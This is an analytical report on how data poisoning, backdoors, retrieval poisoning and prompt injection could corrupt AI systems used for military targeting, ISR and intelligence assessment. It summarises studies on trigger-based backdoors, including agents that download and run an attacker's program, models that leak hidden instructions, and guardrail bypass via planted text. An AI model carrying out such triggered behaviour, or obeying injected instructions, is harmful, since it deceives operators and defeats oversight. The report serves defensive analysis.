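# Effects of poisoned AI intelligence analysis on targeting, ISR pipelines and cyber defence

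## What does it mean for AI intelligence analysis to be poisoned?

AI intelligence analysis is the use of machine-learning software to sort reports, find objects in imagery, rank threats and raise alarms for people who then decide what to do. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, network defenders, emergency services and banks rely on it. The software's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from and, in many systems, the documents it looks up while answering. An adversary poisons the analysis by corrupting this data so that the outputs are wrong in a way that suits the adversary.

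*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, claims that poisoning can distort intelligence assessments, targeting, cyber defence, emergency response and financial monitoring. It can also distort intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and processing of sensor data to find and track things of military interest. A conventional cyber operation usually requires access to a protected system, and propaganda requires an audience. Poisoning can work without either, because organisations fetch the corrupted material themselves when they scrape public data, reuse a free model or connect a search tool. According to the INSS summary, the user "may never see the original manipulation" and encounters only its effects, in a search result or a recommendation.

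Hershkovitz maps the weak points onto a three-storey building. The ground floor is data, which covers how information gets in, who labels it and where it came from. The middle floor is the algorithm, meaning the training process and the resulting model. The top floor is the application, where outputs reach people and institutions. Corruption on the ground floor may become visible only at the top, as a slanted assessment or a wrong classification. The map is useful, but it also puts deepfake campaigns and networks of fake personas on the top floor, and those can deceive people directly without corrupting any model.

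### From collection to action

The systems differ a good deal between a bank and an air force, but most follow some version of the same sequence.

1. Collection brings in satellite images, network logs, news pages or bank transactions. A gap or a planted record at this point looks, further on, like a fact about the world.
2. Labelling attaches an answer to each example. A person, often a contractor, marks a picture "launcher" or "truck". A wrong label that recurs often enough becomes a rule, and the finished model repeats the mistake on similar pictures.
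3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The error now has no visible location. If the test pictures came from the same faulty batch, the model also passes its test.
4. Retrieval happens in many systems built on language models, which fetch documents to answer a question (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation). A false document turns up later as a fluent sentence, perhaps with a reference attached.
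5. The output is a box on an image, a score, a ranked list or a paragraph. A threshold at the wrong level drops a faint detection here, or a summary loses the word "possibly", and the reader gets more certainty than the data supports.
6. Review puts a person in front of the output. The reviewer can reject a false alarm but may never see the launcher that the detector passed over.
7. Action follows: a strike, a blocked account, an ambulance on its way to an address. By then the error looks like a decision that somebody made for good reasons.

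Hershkovitz considers data collection the most exposed step because developers depend on public and outsourced data of uncertain reliability. Cleaning the data does not always help, since routine normalisation and deduplication can remove the irregularities that would have pointed to tampering.

The sequence can also loop when analysts' feedback is used to retrain the model. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes software that searches satellite imagery worldwide, and its developers were working on a function to retrain it automatically from analysts' feedback. With such a function, an analyst who wrongly confirms a decoy also mislabels a training example. For this reason, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American and allied partners, calls for fresh validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a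 model.

### One launcher, six ways to miss it

Suppose an agency uses a detector to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers and a language-model assistant to answer analysts' questions from a library of reports. A launcher stands at the edge of a wood, and its owner wants the agency to miss it.

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data from which a system learns. For example, an owner of launchers might slip images of them into the training set months ahead, labelled "civilian truck", so that the finished detector misses real launchers. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers both inserting new samples and modifying existing ones. Poisoning can also work without false labels. In a "clean-label" attack, the adversary alters only the images and honest labellers label them, which is realistic wherever outsiders can submit examples but don't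 control the labels.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Here the planted pictures all carry a mark, such as a chevron painted on the launcher's roof, and the detector learns to ignore launchers with that mark while still finding the others as well as before. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. In this example, the mark has to appear in the training pictures and on the roofs of the real launchers. An adversary who supplies the model can instead build the association directly into its parameters.

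Evasion changes the input to a detector without altering the detector itself. A crew might cover its launcher with netting, or attach a patterned panel that confuses image classifiers, so that an uncompromised model gives a wrong answer. Placing a plywood decoy in the next field is also evasion, and causes a false alarm. Writers on the subject often confuse evasion with poisoning. Hershkovitz illustrates the poisoning of military sensors with a well-known experiment in which researchers put a sticker on a stop sign and vision models read it as a speed-limit sign. That experiment is evidence about evasion, because the researchers had not touched the training data, and NIST lists such misread signs under altered inputs. Shaza Arif, writing in 2025 for The Forge, an Australian defence website, does distinguish the two. Arif suggests that evasion might impair a radar at the time of use, while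 poisoning during training might leave a sonar classifier unable to tell friendly ships from hostile ones, but gives no measurements for either.

Retrieval poisoning attacks the assistant by planting false documents in the sources it searches, without changing the model. The owner gets a report into the library, or onto a website that the assistant searches, stating that the site by the wood is a disused depot. An analyst who asks the assistant what is there gets that answer. Deleting the report fixes the problem unless the organisation has already trained its next model on the library. Hershkovitz points out that the falsehood then passes into that model's parameters.

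Prompt injection also arrives in a document the model reads, but the document contains an instruction, perhaps in text that a human reader cannot see, to leave launchers out of any summary, and the model follows it. This works because a language model takes in data and commands through the same channel. Everything else in the document can be true, so fact-checking that would find a false report may miss an injection, which requires a search for embedded commands. NIST classifies the poisoning of a retrieval library as indirect prompt injection, so anyone comparing figures needs to check whether an experiment tested false content or embedded instructions.

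Data can go stale without an adversary. The detector may have learned from pictures of an older launcher, and the army has since bought one with a different chassis, or the newest image may be three days old and the launcher arrived yesterday. The nearest official term is data drift, which the NSA defines as a change in the statistical properties of a system's inputs from those of its training data. The agency's rule of thumb is that slow decline suggests drift, while an abrupt, dramatic change suggests an adversary. That seems fair for crude attacks, but drift can also be abrupt, as when a data feed switches from miles to kilometres, one of the guidance's own examples. The rule can also miss a backdoor, which produces no noticeable change until somebody paints the chevron that triggers it.

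All six cases can look identical on the analyst's screen, which shows no launcher. Telling them apart requires ground truth (independent knowledge of what is really there) and provenance (the record of where each piece of data came from and how it has changed). Until someone has established the cause, "corrupted output" is a safer term than "poisoned" for an answer that is wrong because of its data or model, since "poisoned" implies an attacker.

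### What the attacker wants

An adversary may simply want to make the system perform worse. NIST calls this an availability attack because it leaves the owner without a usable tool. In an early example, researchers added long runs of words from legitimate mail to the spam used to train a filter, and the filter then flagged more legitimate mail as spam. Damage on this scale usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. This makes the attack less useful for hiding a launcher, because an agency that sees its detector failing will retrain it or switch it off.

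An attack that makes the system wrong about one thing is much harder to notice. The detector still finds aircraft, tanks and most launchers, but fails on one vehicle type or at one base. Hershkovitz reports that effective attacks keep accuracy on clean data within about 1% of the original model's. NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously challenging to defend against, and cites a theoretical result showing that any defence is limited when the attack covers a whole subgroup of the data, such as every picture of one kind of vehicle.

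Distrust is a further problem, and it may not require any poisoning. Hershkovitz argues that suspicion alone can lead commanders to slow down, overrule the software or abandon it, losing the speed they adopted it for. A boast, a leak or a clumsy attack that everyone notices but that otherwise fails might be enough. NIST has no separate category for this because it classifies attacks by their effects on the system (its availability, its integrity, the privacy of its data), not on the people around it. Hershkovitz relies on policy writing rather than an experiment, so the size of the effect is an open question.

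### Counting errors when targets are rare

To know whether an attack has worked, or whether the detector was any good beforehand, one has to count two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm with nothing there. A false negative is a real target that the detector missed. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The base rate is how common real targets are among all the scenes it examines. Writing $r$ for recall, $b$ for the base rate and $f$ for the share of empty scenes that set off an alarm:

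$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, even a very small $f$ buries the real alarms under false ones.

Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, show how large this effect is. Their models are now old, but the arithmetic still holds. They tested a detector on a collection with 101 missile sites and 404 empty scenes. It found 99% of the sites and raised an alarm on about 0.25% of the empty scenes, giving a precision of roughly 99%. Then they searched some 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China that contained 16 known sites. The detector found all 16, but in a list of 354 candidates, so its precision was 4.5%. Precision fell because sites were much rarer in the search area, not because the detector had got worse. They calculate that, by the same logic, a detector with 99% accuracy would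 make 88,000 errors over an area of just 10,000 square kilometres.

The first two rows below come from that search and an earlier one over the same area. The last two are invented examples of what two kinds of attack might do to the newer detector.

| Detector | Sites found (of 16) | Sites missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector | 16 | 0 | about 2,084 | 100% | 0.8% |
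| Newer detector | 16 | 0 | 338 | 100% | 4.5% |
| Newer, with one site hidden (invented) | 15 | 1 | 338 | 94% | 4.2% |
| Newer, worse in general (invented) | 12 | 4 | 3,000 | 75% | 0.4% |

A detector with low precision can still be useful. People reviewed the earlier detector's roughly 2,100 candidates in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a traditional visual search. That left little more than a second for each candidate, however, and Cannaday and colleagues warn that large numbers of errors quickly lead to "error fatigue" in analysts. They cut the errors by more than 85%, without losing a site, by also looking for parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles.

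The row with one hidden site is the worrying one, because its precision is almost unchanged. An agency can calculate precision by counting the alarms its analysts reject, but nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many targets there really are. Even the researchers' list of 16 sites had needed correcting, since two of them were found only through the earlier machine-assisted search. An attacker who causes false negatives therefore lowers recall, the figure the defender is least able to measure.

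### How much of the claim rests on evidence

Hershkovitz writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases as real-world examples. Two happened outside a laboratory. In 2016 a coordinated group fed racist material to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and Tay was producing such material itself within 16 hours of its launch. The Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites, has got links to its pages into Wikipedia, which developers of language models use as training data. The other two are research. In 2023 a team demonstrated that outsiders could tamper with Wikipedia snapshots and large image collections, and a 2018 study used poisoned samples to change the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by an average of 93% for three-quarters of patients.

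None of the four involves a military or intelligence system. The memorandum's examples of under-reported enemy vehicles and hostile ships that pass as friendly are hypothetical, and its argument that dormant triggers weaken deterrence also rests on a scenario. Hershkovitz accepts that attacks on the training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical.

The general claim may still be right, because laboratory work shows that the mechanisms function, and a government that found a poisoned targeting system would have good reason to keep it secret. But showing that a model can learn a false pattern does not show that an adversary can misdirect a strike. To do that, the attacker has to reach data that the organisation uses. The fault then has to survive cleaning, training and testing, change an output that matters, and go uncaught by reviewers and second sources until somebody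 acts on it. An agency with its own satellites is exposed at different points from a bank that buys its data from vendors, so evidence from one field cannot be assumed to apply to another.

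## How does corrupted data get into a model, and how much does it take?

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web, to give the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of chosen examples to follow instructions or do a particular job. Corrupted data can enter at either stage, and an agency that fine-tunes somebody else's model inherits any corruption from its earlier training.

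Attackers have six main routes, which differ mostly in how close to the agency they have to get.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Does a classified network block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web data | The ability to post or host something that a crawler collects | No, if the agency imports a model trained outside |
| Labelling contractors | A job, or a recruit, at the firm that labels the examples | Partly: it keeps out labellers without clearance |
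| Downloaded models and adapters | An account on a site where people share models | No: the file carries the fault across |
| Fine-tuning on operational data | None to the network, only a presence where the sensors look | No |
| User feedback | An account that can rate or correct outputs | Mostly, though honest users can still confirm a decoy |
| Insiders | Legitimate access to the data, the training code or the finished model | No |

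A classified network blocks connections from outside, but this does little about a fault that was already in a model before someone brought the model onto the network. The same is true of a fault in an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes a larger model's behaviour.

An adversary can corrupt operational data without breaking into the training dataset, because its own activity produces some of that data. An army that knows a satellite is overhead can park its vehicles in misleading patterns, and an intruder's traffic ends up in the logs used to train a network monitor. This method is much harder than inserting files into a dataset, because the adversary has to act out the false pattern often and consistently enough for a model to learn it. The experiments described below all avoid that difficulty because the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves.

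Labellers and other contributors need to poison only a modest share of the training data to corrupt a model. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples into fine-tuning sets of 2,500 to 10,000, aiming to make the finished model leak its owner's private training data. The attack worked about as well when the poisoned examples made up 1% of the set as when they made up 4%.

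Insiders can also make it easier to poison data from outside. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with advanced models, treats poisoned pretraining and post-training data as the main routes of attack and lists states and insiders among the likely attackers. In its fictional opening scenario, Chinese operatives phish engineers at an AI company to learn how its data filters work. They use what they learn to flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters, and the company's own crawler collects it.

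### Buying a piece of the training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an outsider to do so.

One attack exploits the way people distribute large image collections. The maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains eventually lapse, and whoever buys one can serve a different picture to everybody who downloads the collection afterwards. At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each. For LAION-400M, that is around 40,000 images. On a private copy, Carlini and colleagues needed to swap only 1,000 images to make a model misclassify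 a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The other method exploits Wikipedia's snapshots, which developers use for training because the site forbids crawling its live pages. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a page is copied. The edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this, and they accept that bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also searched two image collections for signs of earlier attacks using the domain method and found none.

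Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes, so downloaders can reject substitutes. But strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data, because resizing or re-encoding a picture is enough to break the match. When Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

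Fingerprints also do nothing for ordinary web text, where there is no trusted original to compare with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, and followed simulated comments through the cleaning steps that a real open model's developers used. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters for language and quality:

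$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training set. Even that rate would affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to the same corpus. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. However, they posted nothing on live sites, some of which would block a bot. Another developer's filters might also be stricter. They also tried advertisements, which failed because the ads' content never reached the extracted text.

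At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download). Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote. The case involved one person and a chatbot's guardrails, which is very different from a state corrupting an intelligence assessment, but it suggests that an outsider can get text into the training data of a major model.

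### The 250-document study

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. Since developers train larger models on more text, this implied that larger models were harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

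The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), a standard ratio for using a computing budget well. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

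The researchers measured the attack's effect by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German on a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The result was similar in fine-tuning, where they taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made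 little difference. They note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors whom an adversary might infiltrate, but that the practicality of such an attack is less well studied.

The result is solid for what it covers, but people often apply it too broadly. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far bigger, yet Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size". Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test image detectors, or whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

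### Why the count matters more than the percentage

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The table compares that total with the training data of the smallest and largest models in the study, and shows how much an attacker would have needed if the amount needed were a fixed percentage of the training data.

| | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
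| Model size | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the dose were 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed if the dose were 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents that sufficed in the experiment | 250 | 250 |

In the experiment, poisoning the larger model took the same amount of corrupted data as poisoning the smaller one. It would have taken about 22 times as much if the attacker had to corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data. The larger training set also has more places to hide the corrupted data.

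A larger training set makes the defender's job harder. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the two sets hold about 12 million and 260 million documents. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random from the smaller set has about a 19% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. In the larger set, the chance is about 1%. Random spot checks will probably miss a small, fixed number of poisoned documents, so a filter has to catch nearly all of them.

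One probable reason clean text doesn't drown out the poison is that the trigger never occurs in it, so it contains nothing that contradicts the planted rule. Clean text may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists made without the name or the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

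Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects and tends to attribute the behaviour to the task. Adding clean examples, in which the same task appears without the behaviour, shifts that attribution to the trigger. They saw the same pattern in a small image classifier that had learned to classify digits marked with a white patch as sevens. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised its error rate on other marked digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the clean ones have to resemble them closely. Even so, a contractor's batch could look harmless when an agency tests it alone, then plant a backdoor when the agency mixes it with its own data.

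Percentages do matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a language model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of its training tokens, and found that a power law fits well:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The experiments needed larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. Degrading a whole model takes more effort as the training set grows, whereas planting a single hidden rule takes about the same effort whatever the set's size.

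### From gibberish to a harmful action

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which the model downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever a trigger appears. They trained three models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned only the pretraining text. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands.

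With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model followed the rule on 92.7% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. The smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, so an ordinary request from the victim could set it off. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's success rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary test questions.

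The poisoned documents that worked best stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a manual or change log might. Documents that showed the behaviour in a conversation did much worse, even though they looked more like what the agent would later see. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out, because prose is harder to single out than a transcript.

The dose was much larger than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, the backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. That was a single training run with the weaker, rare-string trigger, so it probably understates what the file-path trigger could do at the same dose. Still, the finding that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish doesn't show that 250 can make it take harmful actions. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in the largest commercial models,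 since success rose with model size in every configuration. But their largest model is smaller than the largest in the 2025 study, so this is an extrapolation.

### What later fine-tuning keeps

If ten agencies adapt the same poisoned model, one attack might reach all ten, depending on whether the fault remains after each agency's own training.

The mathematics of a single training step gives some guidance. Clean training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that most reduces the error on the clean task, which is the opposite of the gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ measure how badly the model performs the planted behaviour, with gradient $g_{\text{bd}}$. To a first approximation, after one step:

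$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{clean}})\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\;g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{bd}}$$

If the product of the two gradients is negative, clean training gradually weakens the backdoor. If it is near zero, the backdoor stays as it was, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses this approximation to argue that a backdoor's survival should depend on its initial strength and on whether the two gradients align or conflict.

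In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how well backdoors survive fine-tuning in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They assumed that an attacker publishes a poisoned model and then has no access to it. The user fine-tunes the model first on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted, then on programming and mathematics. In a model with one billion parameters, a backdoor with a plain trigger worked 87% of the time at release, 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. When Cui and colleagues instead chose trigger words that aligned the gradients from the poisoned and clean training data, the backdoor worked 100% of the time at release and after both rounds.

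How the user fine-tunes also matters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the purpose-built backdoor fell to 67% when the second round left out examples of the original task, but the model also got worse at that task. The backdoor stayed at 100% when the second round included those examples or when part of the model was frozen. An agency that tries to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore preserve the backdoor too. Fine-tuning through an adapter could carry a similar risk, because it leaves the original parameters unchanged.

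Other backdoors partly survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted one that leaks the operator's hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length, then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted stories with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a fine-tuned model that never had the backdoor, so an agency that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

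Planted opinions seem to fade more easily than backdoors. Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining text to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 points. Larger models kept proportionally less of the slant, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more of the backdoor. This may be because instruction tuning teaches a model to answer comparisons evenly, which counteracts the slant, while clean examples never contain the trigger and so don't change the model's response to it. That is a guess, since the two teams also used different models and training data.

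The claim that one poisoned model could spread to many agencies is credible for a backdoor designed to persist, but fairly weak for a crude trigger or a general slant. None of these studies tracked one model across several organisations with different data and habits. The attacker would also have to get the trigger into the input of each agency's model, or choose one that occurs there naturally.

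### "But military models use classified data"

One objection is that armed forces train their targeting systems on data from their own sensors and archives, labelled by people with security clearance, rather than on blog comments. I think this objection is largely right for a detector trained from scratch on an agency's own satellite images.

 The web routes close, and the attacker is left with labellers, insiders and whatever can be staged in front of the cameras.

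Many military systems are not trained from scratch. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that commercial AI companies are working with armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data. These models learned most of what they know from the open web, and the classified data is added only in the last stage of training. The paper also cites a contractor, Primer Technologies, that advertised a platform for generating targeting reports from open sources. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Gospel and Lavender, two targeting systems used in Gaza, are not models of this kind, so the point does not apply to every system.

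It is hard to say how much military AI relies on web-trained models. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. That increase shows rapid adoption, but the totals cover all kinds of AI and don't separate out systems that use web-trained models.

An isolated network limits what an inherited backdoor can do. The agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned has to fetch its program from the attacker's server, which it can't do without an outside connection. But a backdoor that makes a model leave a marked vehicle out of a summary can still work, because it only needs a report or an image in which the mark appears.

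Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models altogether, and they argue that narrow, purpose-built models do better at a given task. That is plausible for finding launchers in satellite images, but less so for an assistant that has to read and summarise reports in a dozen languages, because that ability comes from pretraining on far more text than any agency could check by hand.

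## What happens to an intelligence assessment when its sources are corrupted?

Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant whether an enemy brigade has left its garrison for the border. The move would be at most a few days old, too recent to be in the model's training data, so the answer depends on the reports the software finds in its library. This makes retrieval poisoning, which means planting false documents in that library, attractive to an adversary. Unlike poisoning training data, it doesn't require waiting for the next training run, so the adversary can time the falsehood to suit a crisis.

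### How a document becomes an answer

Most of these assistants search using a small neural network called an encoder, which turns the question and each document into vectors, lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning. The software scores every document by how close its vector is to the question's and copies the top few, often five, into the prompt of the model that writes the answer. No step in this basic design tests whether a document is true. The score measures whether a document is on the same subject as the question, so a false report about the brigade can score as high as a true one.

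A planted document must first rank among the few documents retrieved for the model. It competes mainly with other documents on the same subject, so the library's coverage of that subject matters much more than its total size. If a library holds five million reports but only four mention a brigade's garrison, a planted fifth will almost certainly reach the model.

For the attack to succeed, the model must then adopt the document's claim, even though other documents or its own training may contradict it. Models rely heavily on the text they are given, which is why people give them documents. This reliance can cause errors even without an adversary. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes outdated documents overriding answers that a model would have got right without them.

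Finally, the model may drop caveats when it condenses what it has read, or put them where few people will see them. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked chatbots about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that there seemed to be no official confirmation.

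### Five texts in a library of millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on planted documents. They took 100 factual questions from each of three public collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. For every question, they added five short texts to the library. Each text contained wording close to the question, so that the search would pick it, and a passage that stated the wrong answer. In the harder version, the attacker could not read the library, query the model or inspect the search software. The table shows the results of that version with PaLM 2, then a leading Google model.

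| Library | Genuine texts | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer 88% to 98% of the time.

The assistant retrieved five texts per question and the researchers had planted five, so in the first library about 96% of what the model read was false. It had almost nothing true to compare with, which helps explain the result. Zou and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, which is more informative. They planted the false passages without the wording that attracts the search, and these made up about 48% of the retrieved texts. The model still gave the false answer 69% of the time, though 48% is an average and false texts may have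 filled most of the prompt for some questions. Texts that matched the question but stated no false answer produced the false answer only 3% of the time.

Later attacks needed less planted material. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. One text cannot displace all the genuine ones, so the model must have used the false text even though true ones were available.

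Newer assistants work as agents that search, read and search again, but they may still accept a single false document. In the test described in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), an agent gets ten rounds before it has to answer. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six frontier models on an artificial internet, and their accuracy fell sharply when one plausible false article was placed at the top of the search results. The models had unlimited access to true articles, but they did little further searching and their confidence poorly matched their accuracy. Because the experiment fixed the false article in first position, it measures how readily a model adopts a false claim but not how hard it is to get one to the top of a real search engine.

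All the attacks on single questions also assume that the attacker knows what the analyst will ask. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes a way around this. Agents often fetch the same discussion threads for many related questions, so one comment on a popular thread might influence answers to questions the attacker never anticipated. The paper measures a page's "recurrence", the share of related questions for which an agent fetches it. An agent that fetches the page may still cut off the comment or ignore it, so the paper separately counts how often the agent receives the planted text, cites the page and mentions the attacker's subject.

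Defences have had mixed success. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the text and filtering out improbable strings, and found both insufficient, probably because the planted passages were ordinary prose. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity while it answers. An agency could use this method on a model it runs itself, but usually not on one it rents through an interface. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) adds a second AI agent to check the evidence, and tests it on a library in which 30% of the documents are false, a far higher share than an adversary would need. The tests include swapped names and numbers, which leave no odd wording. When the documents were bare claims of 8 to 12 words, similar to "Brigade left garrison Tuesday, heading north", about 70% of the checker's factuality scores were inconclusive, and the researchers had to lengthen the documents.

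### Three reports or one?

Suppose the assistant finds three reports that the brigade has moved, and cites all three. Before reading them, the analyst thought there was a 10% chance of a move. Each report is the kind of evidence that turns up four times as often when a brigade has moved as when it hasn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability most easily in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

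Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a brigade has moved at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then receives three reports that it has. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 4, giving 64 to 9, or about 88%. If all three repeat one genuine source, the odds rise only to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the adversary planted that source and would have done so whether or not the brigade moved, the odds stay at 1 to 9.

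| What the three reports are | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Copies of one informative source | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Copies of a planted source | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The wording on the screen can be identical in all three cases. A commander might well act on a figure of 88% but ask for another satellite pass at 31%. Most of the error comes from counting one source three times, which can happen without an adversary. This is a common-source error, a mistake that several reports share because they rely on the same faulty source. An adversary can make it worse with little effort, since five copies treated as independent would raise the figure to 99%.

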